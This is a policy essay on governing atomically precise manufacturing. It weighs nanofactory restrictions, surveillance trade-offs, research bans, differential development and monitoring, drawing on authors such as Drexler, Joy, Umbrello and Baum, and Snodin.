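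All versions of the guidelines cite the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on genetic engineering as a successful example, because private laboratories followed them voluntarily. However, the NIH funded much of the research in that field and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. No funder has similar influence over APM, and the leading published experiments come from a private company. Jacobstein conceded that openly discussing long-term dangers and regulation had made the guidelines harder to accept.

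Joy suggested using insurance to give companies a reason to comply, and the guidelines included a version of his idea in which certified developers would pay lower premiums. This could encourage good laboratory practice, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no insurer could pay for one and a group planning an attack would not buy a policy.

### Nanofactories with a permitted list

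Drexler told Open Philanthropy that designers could build nanofactories able to make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. Phoenix and Treder (2003), founders of a small research group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed something similar in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*. People everywhere would use fairly large, self-contained nanofactories under central control. Special design software would let them invent new products, but only within safe limits.

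For example, a nanofactory might run only files digitally signed by a central authority. Someone who wanted a new kind of water filter would submit the design, and the authority would check it before signing. Approval could be automatic for designs made entirely from parts already known to be safe.

The most important item to leave off the list would be another nanofactory. One kilogram of unrestricted equipment could multiply into a whole industry within months. If it could not make more nanofactories, it would produce about 120 kilograms of other goods a year at Snodin's rate, or nearly nine tonnes at Drexler's. That could still be enough for a terrible attack, but not to equip an army or supply every other extremist group.

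The drawback of this rule is that people could not use one factory to build more wherever they wanted them. Central sites would have to make and deliver every factory, but they could make them quickly, so the public would probably still get most of the benefit. A sealed factory the size of a microwave oven is also easier to count and recall than a supply of parts for building more factories.

### One programme for the world

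The Center wanted a single international programme to develop APM, followed by widespread but restricted use of the results. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports that the Center had identified eleven major risks, including arms races, cheap surveillance devices and grey goo. The Center argued that several competing programmes would give thieves more targets, that each country with its own programme might join an arms race, and that restrictions would be harder to enforce.

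A single programme could also supply the authority that restricted nanofactories need. It would keep the unrestricted machines in a few guarded places and distribute the safer ones cheaply. Phoenix and Treder hoped that people with easy access to safe manufacturing would have little reason to seek unrestricted machines. That should be true of people who want cheap goods, but people who want weapons should still have a reason to seek them.

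The proposals protect against different failures:

| Control | Theft | Modification | A second developer | Abuse by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight's built-in safeguards | A thief may lack the special fuel or signal | A skilled engineer might remove them | No protection | Little protection |
| Factories without free-living replicators | A thief can still make weapons and more factories | Creating grey goo would still be a major project | No protection | No protection |
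| Factories with a permitted list | A thief gets one factory's output | One successful break might work on every copy | No protection | The controller decides what people can make |
| One international programme | There are fewer sites to guard | Few people can reach an unrestricted machine | It needs every capable state to join | One body has enormous power |

The main weakness of a permitted list is that owners could modify their machines to get around it. An owner could work on a machine in private for years, with unlimited attempts. Hobbyists have repeatedly broken the locks on phones and games consoles, and a published method often works on every device of the same model. Physical limits would be more reliable than software. If a factory has no tools for making nanofactory parts, its owner cannot add those tools by changing a file.

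Even an unmodified factory could help a violent group by making motors, cameras and light frames, which all have innocent uses but can be combined into a weapon by hand. Banning every component of a drone would mean banning a large share of useful machinery. A permitted list would therefore work best against weapons that depend on special nanoscale parts, and much less well against ordinary ones.

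A second developer would escape all of these controls by building its own unrestricted nanofactory. The 2000 guidelines propose denying rule-breakers access to technology and markets, which might work on a company that needs customers but would have little effect on a secret military programme. Jacobstein warned that a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignored it.

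In 2003, the first programme might have gained a lead of many years. AI would probably shorten that lead, because once one programme had shown that a nanofactory was possible, others could use large numbers of AI systems to try to repeat the result. Keeping development to a single programme would then require the kind of international agreement that states have found difficult to reach on other weapons. Without such an agreement, restricted nanofactories would still make terrorism harder, but they would not stop a rival state.

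### Who controls the controller?

An authority that approved every design would know what everyone was making. It could cut off a region's supplies or reject products that threatened a favoured company. If it also owned the only unrestricted nanofactories, it could arm itself faster than anyone who tried to resist.

Umbrello and Baum discuss the extreme case of an oppressive world government. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that APM could help hostile groups establish one, partly through surveillance. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2008 that this was unlikely as long as enough others also had APM and could oppose them. This poses a serious problem for the Center's plan, because a single programme would remove the competitors Caplan relied on. Spreading unrestricted factories among many groups would protect people better against a tyrant, but it would leave them less protected against terrorists.

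Governments could reduce this conflict by dividing control. For instance, approving a new weapon or an unrestricted factory could require the consent of several rival states, each with its own inspectors at the site. No state could then easily misuse the factories alone. But any of these states could block a useful product, and one whose soldiers guarded the site might seize it.

### Surveillance and its own danger

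In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued that if almost anyone could cause mass destruction, preventing it might require watching everyone closely enough to intervene in time. He imagined people wearing cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings. He suggested that survival might depend on such surveillance, but acknowledged how badly a government could abuse it.

APM could make such a system much cheaper. Umbrello and Baum expect small, inexpensive sensors that are hard to notice, along with the computers and networks to process what they record. These would help the police find small arsenals and might also discourage attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This can work even on terrorists who have no territory and therefore little to fear from retaliation.

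The same sensors could help a government find and punish its critics. Umbrello and Baum describe a scenario in which a country makes millions of hidden devices to spy abroad and later uses them at home in the name of security. They consider a worldwide oppressive government the worst outcome, because it would have no competitors and could last a very long time.

Citizens could use cheap sensors too. People already record police violence on their phones, and Umbrello and Baum think better devices might help citizens expose larger abuses of power. This would help most where courts and newspapers are free to act on the evidence. A dictator who controls both could ignore the recordings and arrest whoever made them.

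Umbrello and Baum could not say whether the overall effect would be good or bad, because it depends on laws and on how much people value privacy compared with security. Laws can also fall behind technology, and Umbrello and Baum cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the police needed a warrant to examine a home with a heat-sensing camera. Finding a hidden nanofactory could raise the same issue. If a one-kilogram machine used 200 kilowatt-hours to make its own weight every three days, it would give off less than three kilowatts of heat, about as much as a kettle. Freitas's satellites could detect a vast swarm of replicators but could not distinguish that machine from household appliances.

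How much surveillance a country needed would therefore depend on which machines its people owned. If the public had only factories that could not make more factories, inspectors could concentrate on the few sites with unrestricted equipment and leave most homes alone. Once unrestricted factories had spread, any house might contain a weapons plant, and the government would have a much stronger case for watching everyone.

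## Should research be sped up, slowed or only watched?

Governments have little reason now to speed up research on atomically precise manufacturing, and banning the research would make them only a little safer. Most people who have studied the choice would rather watch the field and have a few researchers prepare for faster progress. That advice depends on governments being able to act if the technology gets close, and on someone watching the field, which hardly anyone is doing so far.

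### Adding up the effects

Umbrello and Baum made the broadest attempt to work out whether APM would be good for the world on balance. They wrote its total value as

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

where G is its value for material wealth, ε for the environment, M for military affairs, Σ for surveillance outside the military, A for AI and S for space travel. X covers everything else, including effects that nobody has thought of.

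They did not quantify any of these effects. They expected a very large benefit for the environment, a modest one for wealth, and a large but less urgent one for space travel. They counted a faster AI takeoff as a harm and could not tell whether surveillance would help or hurt. In military affairs, they thought nuclear disarmament and violence by small groups might cancel out, though they leaned towards a net benefit.

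That left two large benefits, environmental protection and disarmament, against two large harms, small-group violence and faster AI takeoff. The benefits and harms looked nearly equal, and climate change decided the balance in APM's favor. Umbrello and Baum considered climate change a well-established danger that APM could largely remove. Capturing enough carbon dioxide from the air would take an industry no bigger than car manufacturing and about 1% of the world's energy, and APM might make both cheap. They considered the other dangers more speculative and less affected by APM, since wars depend mainly on politics and AI takeoff on software. They concluded that APM would probably do more good than harm, but that further study could easily reverse this.

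Suppose, for illustration, that we invent scores of +2 for wealth, +6 for disarmament, −6 for small-group violence, +1 for space travel, and zero for surveillance and unknown effects. These add up to +3, and the final total then depends on the scores for the environment and AI.

| Environmental benefit | AI harm of 2 | AI harm of 5 | AI harm of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +11 | +8 | −2 |
| 5 | +6 | +3 | −7 |
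| 2 | +3 | 0 | −10 |

The total is negative whenever the harm from AI exceeds the environmental benefit by more than 3. Both scores have probably fallen since 2018. Solar power could not compete with fossil fuels in most of the world then, but it is now among the cheapest sources of new electricity, so APM would add less. AI has advanced very fast without APM. If both scores were 2, the total would be +3, and cutting the score for disarmament from 6 to 2 would make it negative. The total would then depend mostly on the military effects, which Umbrello and Baum found hard to quantify.

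Their ranking also fits awkwardly with their own definition of society, which includes everyone who will ever live. Suppose APM prevented 10 million deaths from climate change but raised the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to 10 million expected deaths, which cancels the benefit. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse, so under their definition a small change in extinction risk should matter more than almost any other effect.

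Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that adding the terms together also leaves out how they affect each other. Cheap solar power could slow climate change and also run more AI. A catastrophe in one sector would destroy benefits in the others, so if APM brought a 10% chance of one, people would have only a 90% chance of enjoying the other benefits.

Umbrello and Baum also admit that they did not explore governance in depth, although they think the result depends on it in every sector. Half of the paragraph that makes this point was accidentally left out of the journal version of their paper.

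Even if APM would clearly do more good than harm, it would not follow that governments should pay for the research. If someone is going to develop APM anyway, public money mainly makes it arrive sooner, so the question is whether having it early is better than having it late. The money could also do good elsewhere.

### The case for going faster

Drexler argues for developing APM mainly because it would bring what he calls radical abundance. Joy (2000) summarises his books as describing molecular machines that cure cancer and the common cold, bring back extinct species, and make almost any product for no more than the cost of wood. If even a small part of this is right, each year of delay means people die of diseases that medicine could have cured.

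Umbrello and Baum doubt that more goods would make most people much happier. They cite research suggesting that material conditions account for at most about 10% of personal happiness, and they wonder whether people would find less meaning in a life of plenty. That research is a poor guide to how abundance would affect people who lack food or medicine. A more practical difficulty is that these people already go without things that are cheap to make, because they cannot pay or because war or bad government keeps the goods from reaching them.

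People also disagree about whether money would help. Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler thinks progress has stalled because scientists do not agree on whether APM is feasible or how to develop it. In 2015, he and Phoenix thought that substantial investment and an agreed plan might produce a consequential version of APM within a decade. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, but he estimated that about $150 million over ten years, a very small sum by the standards of national research budgets, would make the field grow significantly.

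### What the United States has paid for

The US government has spent heavily on nanotechnology and hardly anything on APM. Federal nanotechnology spending rose from $116 million in 1997, according to ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003), to more than $1.5 billion a year by 2015. The nanotechnology act of 2003 led to the National Academies review, which recommended funding experiments. Nine years after that review, Open Philanthropy found no focused federal effort on APM.

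The Department of Energy came closest to starting one. InterNano, an information service for nanomanufacturing, reports that the department gave small companies APM grants for several years. Its manufacturing office then included APM for the first time in a call for larger projects. Applicants could propose atomically precise filters, catalysts, sensors and computer circuits, as well as tools for positioning molecules. Most of these products would be useful even if nobody built a nanofactory, so funding them was easier to justify to taxpayers.

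The office now has other priorities. In February 2026 Dai (2026), one of its programme managers, described its mission in *Advanced Materials and Manufacturing Innovation for Affordable Reliable Energy Systems* as promoting innovation in the supply of critical minerals, from extraction to finished products. That mission does not mention atomic precision, so supporting APM is no longer one of the office's declared aims, even if some support continues.

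Companies have done most of the work aimed directly at APM. Snodin guessed in 2022 that the world was spending $10 million to $100 million a year on work well directed towards APM, mostly at Canadian Bank Note and Zyvex, in Texas.

Even a cautious government has some reason to fund a little of the research. It could require grant holders to publish their results and follow safety rules, as the NIH did for genetic engineering. Its own staff would also learn how fast the field was moving. But a public programme would also attract other scientists and countries to the field.

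### Should anyone ban the research?

Joy argued that people should give up some technologies altogether, which he called relinquishment. He wanted to limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge because anyone can copy an idea once it exists. He also did not trust a defensive shield.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had realised that such weapons were very hard to develop but would be easy for others to copy. Joy expected enforcement to be difficult, because companies rather than armies were developing the new technologies. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code requiring scientists to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

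Joy's example is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The United States was safe enough without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and a state without APM might have nothing comparable to rely on.

Three years later ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, demanded an immediate halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the tiny particles in cosmetics. It said separately that work on APM should not proceed "even in the laboratory" until society had broadly understood and assessed it. ETC Group also wanted an international convention to evaluate new technologies and a UN centre to monitor the companies behind them.

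ETC Group's demand would have stopped the experiments that have since answered some of the main scientific questions. Moving a few atoms in a vacuum chamber endangers nobody, and without such work society would have had little to assess. The group also did not explain how anyone would know when the assessment was complete. It relied on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should act against serious harm before they have proof of it. But Umbrello and Baum point out that this principle can support either side, because APM might prevent some catastrophes as well as cause others.

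Critics replied quickly. In *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology accused ETC Group of wrongly generalising from biotechnology to nanomaterials and then to APM. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* noted that ETC Group's own director thought nanotechnology might end hunger and disease, yet wanted to delay it.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, made the fullest case against a ban. He argued that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups likely to develop defences. The world would then face the weapons without protection. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalled that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later hit London.

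The British example is weak evidence. The missiles came almost seventy years later from a military programme, and the 1875 law never stopped the British government from running its own. Freitas's general argument is stronger, but it applies mainly once a threat is near. A pause today would delay few defences against nanofactories, because nobody is working on any yet.

He would keep the ban on foraging replicators he proposed in 2000 and regulate other machines according to risk, as governments already do with aircraft. Anyone can fly a kite, pilots need licences, and only a few states may have long-range missiles. An unrestricted nanofactory would not fit into one of these categories because it could make both kites and missiles. Regulators would have to decide what each factory could build before anyone received it.

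Others thought competition ruled out any broad ban. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. An article in *Communications of the ACM* accepted narrow limits but said that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide". So far that has not been true for APM, which nearly every country has ignored for forty years without any visible harm.

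Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares past attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. Bans on cloning humans have held because hardly anyone wants to do it. American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s failed because software is easy to copy.

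A ban on APM would be fairly easy to enforce now, while the work needs expensive equipment and few people do it. Enforcement would become very hard once nanofactories matured, because they would be small, easy to copy and in great demand. Governments could therefore stop the research most easily now, when they know least about whether they should.

### Changing the order of inventions

Sandberg proposes differential technological development, an idea he credits to Bostrom. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. This rests on Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is physically possible. If so, nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, but people may be able to choose which technologies they develop before it. As an example, Sandberg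 says people could in principle have invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, which could have saved the Americas from terrible epidemics.

He describes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies make the dangerous invention itself less harmful, defensive technologies protect against it, and substitutes provide the same benefits in another way.

Substitutes are already reducing the need for APM. Cheap conventional solar panels deliver part of its largest expected benefit, and better batteries and carbon capture would deliver more. As the world needs APM less for the climate, it loses less by waiting. Faster vaccine production would help protect people against engineered diseases, whether or not a nanofactory had made them.

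Safety technologies are harder to develop early. The best candidate is a nanofactory that cannot make another nanofactory, and engineers can hardly test that restriction before a nanofactory exists. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that he knew of no technical research programme for making APM safe, although AI safety already had several. Designers could at least study on paper which tools a factory would need to copy itself, and whether useful factories could work without them.

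Joy eventually moved toward this view. According to Freitas, Joy said in late 2003 that the technologies would not stop on their own and that responsible developers needed a head start. Such a head start is hard to arrange, because a tool that places carbon more reliably advances work on both restricted and unrestricted factories.

### Watching and preparing

Open Philanthropy considered four ways for a donor to help: organising meetings and studies to settle whether APM is feasible, funding policy research, funding technical research, and monitoring the field. It was unsure whether faster progress would be good, and suspected that policy research would achieve little until scientists agreed more about feasibility. Monitoring was attractive because Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought a careful observer would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed APM in secret.

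Snodin wanted somewhat more, and in 2022 suggested that within three years, two or three people should each spend at least half their time on strategy for advanced nanotechnology. He proposed three projects for them. One was to ask well-informed people what they would do if they knew the technology would arrive in 2032, and to keep the plan in reserve. Another was to forecast the technology's main effects and work out what each would require technically. The third was to list the warning signs of fast progress and watch for them.

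He opposed speeding up the technology itself, because its effects could be very good or very bad and waiting would provide more information. Progress might also be hard to slow down again, since visible success attracts money and scientists, which lead to more success. For similar reasons he advised against publicising military uses, which might lead developers to pursue them. Even a careful map of the technical steps could help someone who wanted to develop the technology quickly.

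That advice makes the subject awkward to discuss in public, but governments cannot prepare for weapons that nobody will describe to them. Drexler, Gubrud and others have been publishing warnings since 1986, so general accounts of the danger probably add little to the risk now. A detailed plan for a particular weapon or a shortcut to a working factory could add more, and Snodin suggested that researchers let trusted colleagues decide whether to release such findings.

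80,000 Hours recommended that at least two or three people work on the problem full time. It too warned that raising interest could do harm, and that poor early work might put better researchers off the subject. It ranked APM below pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, partly because people working on those problems have more concrete things to do.

In a simple model, nearly all the value of waiting to develop APM comes from being able to act on what people learn. Suppose APM is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 to the world, and waiting a few years reveals which but reduces the benefit by 5 if APM is good. Developing it now has an expected value of zero. Waiting has an expected value of 47.5 if people can be sure of stopping APM when it is bad, but only 2.5 if they have a 10% chance of stopping it. A group of observers with no influence over governments or companies would therefore be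 of little use.

### Who would get the benefits?

Low production costs do not guarantee low prices. Suppose a nanofactory makes a water filter for $1 and the best ordinary filter costs $20. A company with the only licence could charge $19 and keep nearly all the gain.

Umbrello and Baum warn that licence fees and legal restrictions could confine APM to a privileged class. Workers who lost their jobs might end up poorer than before. In badly governed countries, factions might fight over the new wealth, and a dictator could use it to tighten control.

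The ETC Group report is also mainly about ownership. It argues that past industrial revolutions made many people poorer at first. The group reports that the average height of young military recruits fell during industrialisation in Britain, Sweden, Hungary and the United States, and in some cases took as long as a century to recover. It therefore asks who owns and controls a new technology before asking what the technology can do.

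The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agreed that monopoly was dangerous but drew the opposite conclusion about speed. In *Revolution in a Box*, an interview on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, it called for developing APM as quickly as was safe. It wanted to prevent any one nation, bloc or multinational company from monopolising the technology, and to share the benefits widely to avoid a "nano-divide" between rich and poor.

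The proposal's two aims conflict to some extent, because the central authority in charge of its restricted nanofactories could also set prices. One solution would be to have a safety body decide what people may make, while competing suppliers provide the approved machines under rules that cap licence fees. Governments that pay for research could also demand cheap licences for poor countries in return.

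Patents may matter less than critics fear if progress is slow. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so one filed in 2026 would expire around 2046. But if AI produced a working nanofactory in the 2030s, whoever held the early patents could control a large part of the world's manufacturing. Trade secrets and design files have no fixed expiry date.

### Is the whole discussion premature?

Umbrello and Baum cite ethicists, including Alfred Nordmann and Armin Grunwald, who argue that speculation about APM does harm because it takes attention away from existing nanotechnology and makes unlikely futures seem more credible than they are.

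The publicity around the ETC Group report supports them. The report was mostly about present-day products and their owners, but when Prince Charles took an interest in it, the publicity centred on grey goo. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) pointed out that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing. The possible health effects of nanoparticles already in use received less attention than machines nobody could build.

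Early forecasts have also been poor. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that APM would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within one. A government that had reorganised its defence policy around either forecast would have wasted a lot of money.

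Umbrello and Baum reply with two arguments from the philosopher Rebecca Roache. The first is that an unlikely event can deserve attention if its consequences would be large enough. The second is that a field's direction is easier to change before institutions, careers and investors depend on it. This second argument draws on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's work in 1980, which holds that by the time people know enough about a new technology to decide how to control it, they can no longer do so easily.

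The dilemma leaves open how early to start, but it supports cheap steps that will be useful under many forecasts, such as following the experiments and studying how inspections might work. It gives much less support to detailed rules, which soon go out of date, as Altmann's chapter on assemblers did.

The complaint about wasted attention is also hard to defend at the present scale, since two or three researchers divert almost nothing from the study of nanoparticles or AI. Nordmann and Grunwald's concern about credibility is more serious. Writers can best address it by saying which claims rest on experiments and which on calculations or guesses.

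### Have the warning signs appeared?

Some of the signs that these authors wanted people to watch for have already appeared, one of them before they published their lists.

| Proposed sign | Proposed by | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies form to do the research | 80,000 Hours | Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note were already doing it in 2022 |
| Surprisingly fast progress with scanning probes | Snodin | Chemists can place carbon reliably, but only in tiny patterns and extreme cold |
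| AI speeds up the relevant sciences | Snodin | Clearly true of protein design, much less so of mechanosynthesis |
| Leading scientists suddenly stop publishing | Snodin | The Ottawa team has started publishing |

Progress in moving atoms with scanning probes is the most important sign to watch. In 2022 Snodin thought this technique had improved little since IBM first demonstrated it in 1989, and he did not consider it the most promising route to atomically precise manufacturing. But he said unexpectedly fast progress with it was perhaps the most likely way for his forecast of slow development to be wrong. The experiments since then show that kind of progress, although they remain very far from a factory.

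There is good reason for a larger effort than two or three part-time researchers, but not for an emergency programme. A sensible next step would be a new scientific review of feasibility. The National Academies committee had almost no experiments to judge in 2006, whereas a new committee could examine measured success rates and known failures. The review would also weaken Open Philanthropy's reason for postponing policy research, which was that scientists disagreed about whether the technology was possible.

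The reviewers could also agree in advance on what should trigger a stronger response. If a second laboratory repeated the carbon placement, governments might pay for permanent monitoring. If anyone built a machine that made some of its own working parts, governments would need to start negotiating limits at once, because the doubling times estimated by Drexler and Snodin could then begin to matter. Snodin's exercise of planning for arrival in 2032 would be a good way to choose these triggers. That date was ten years away when he proposed the exercise and is now less than six years away.
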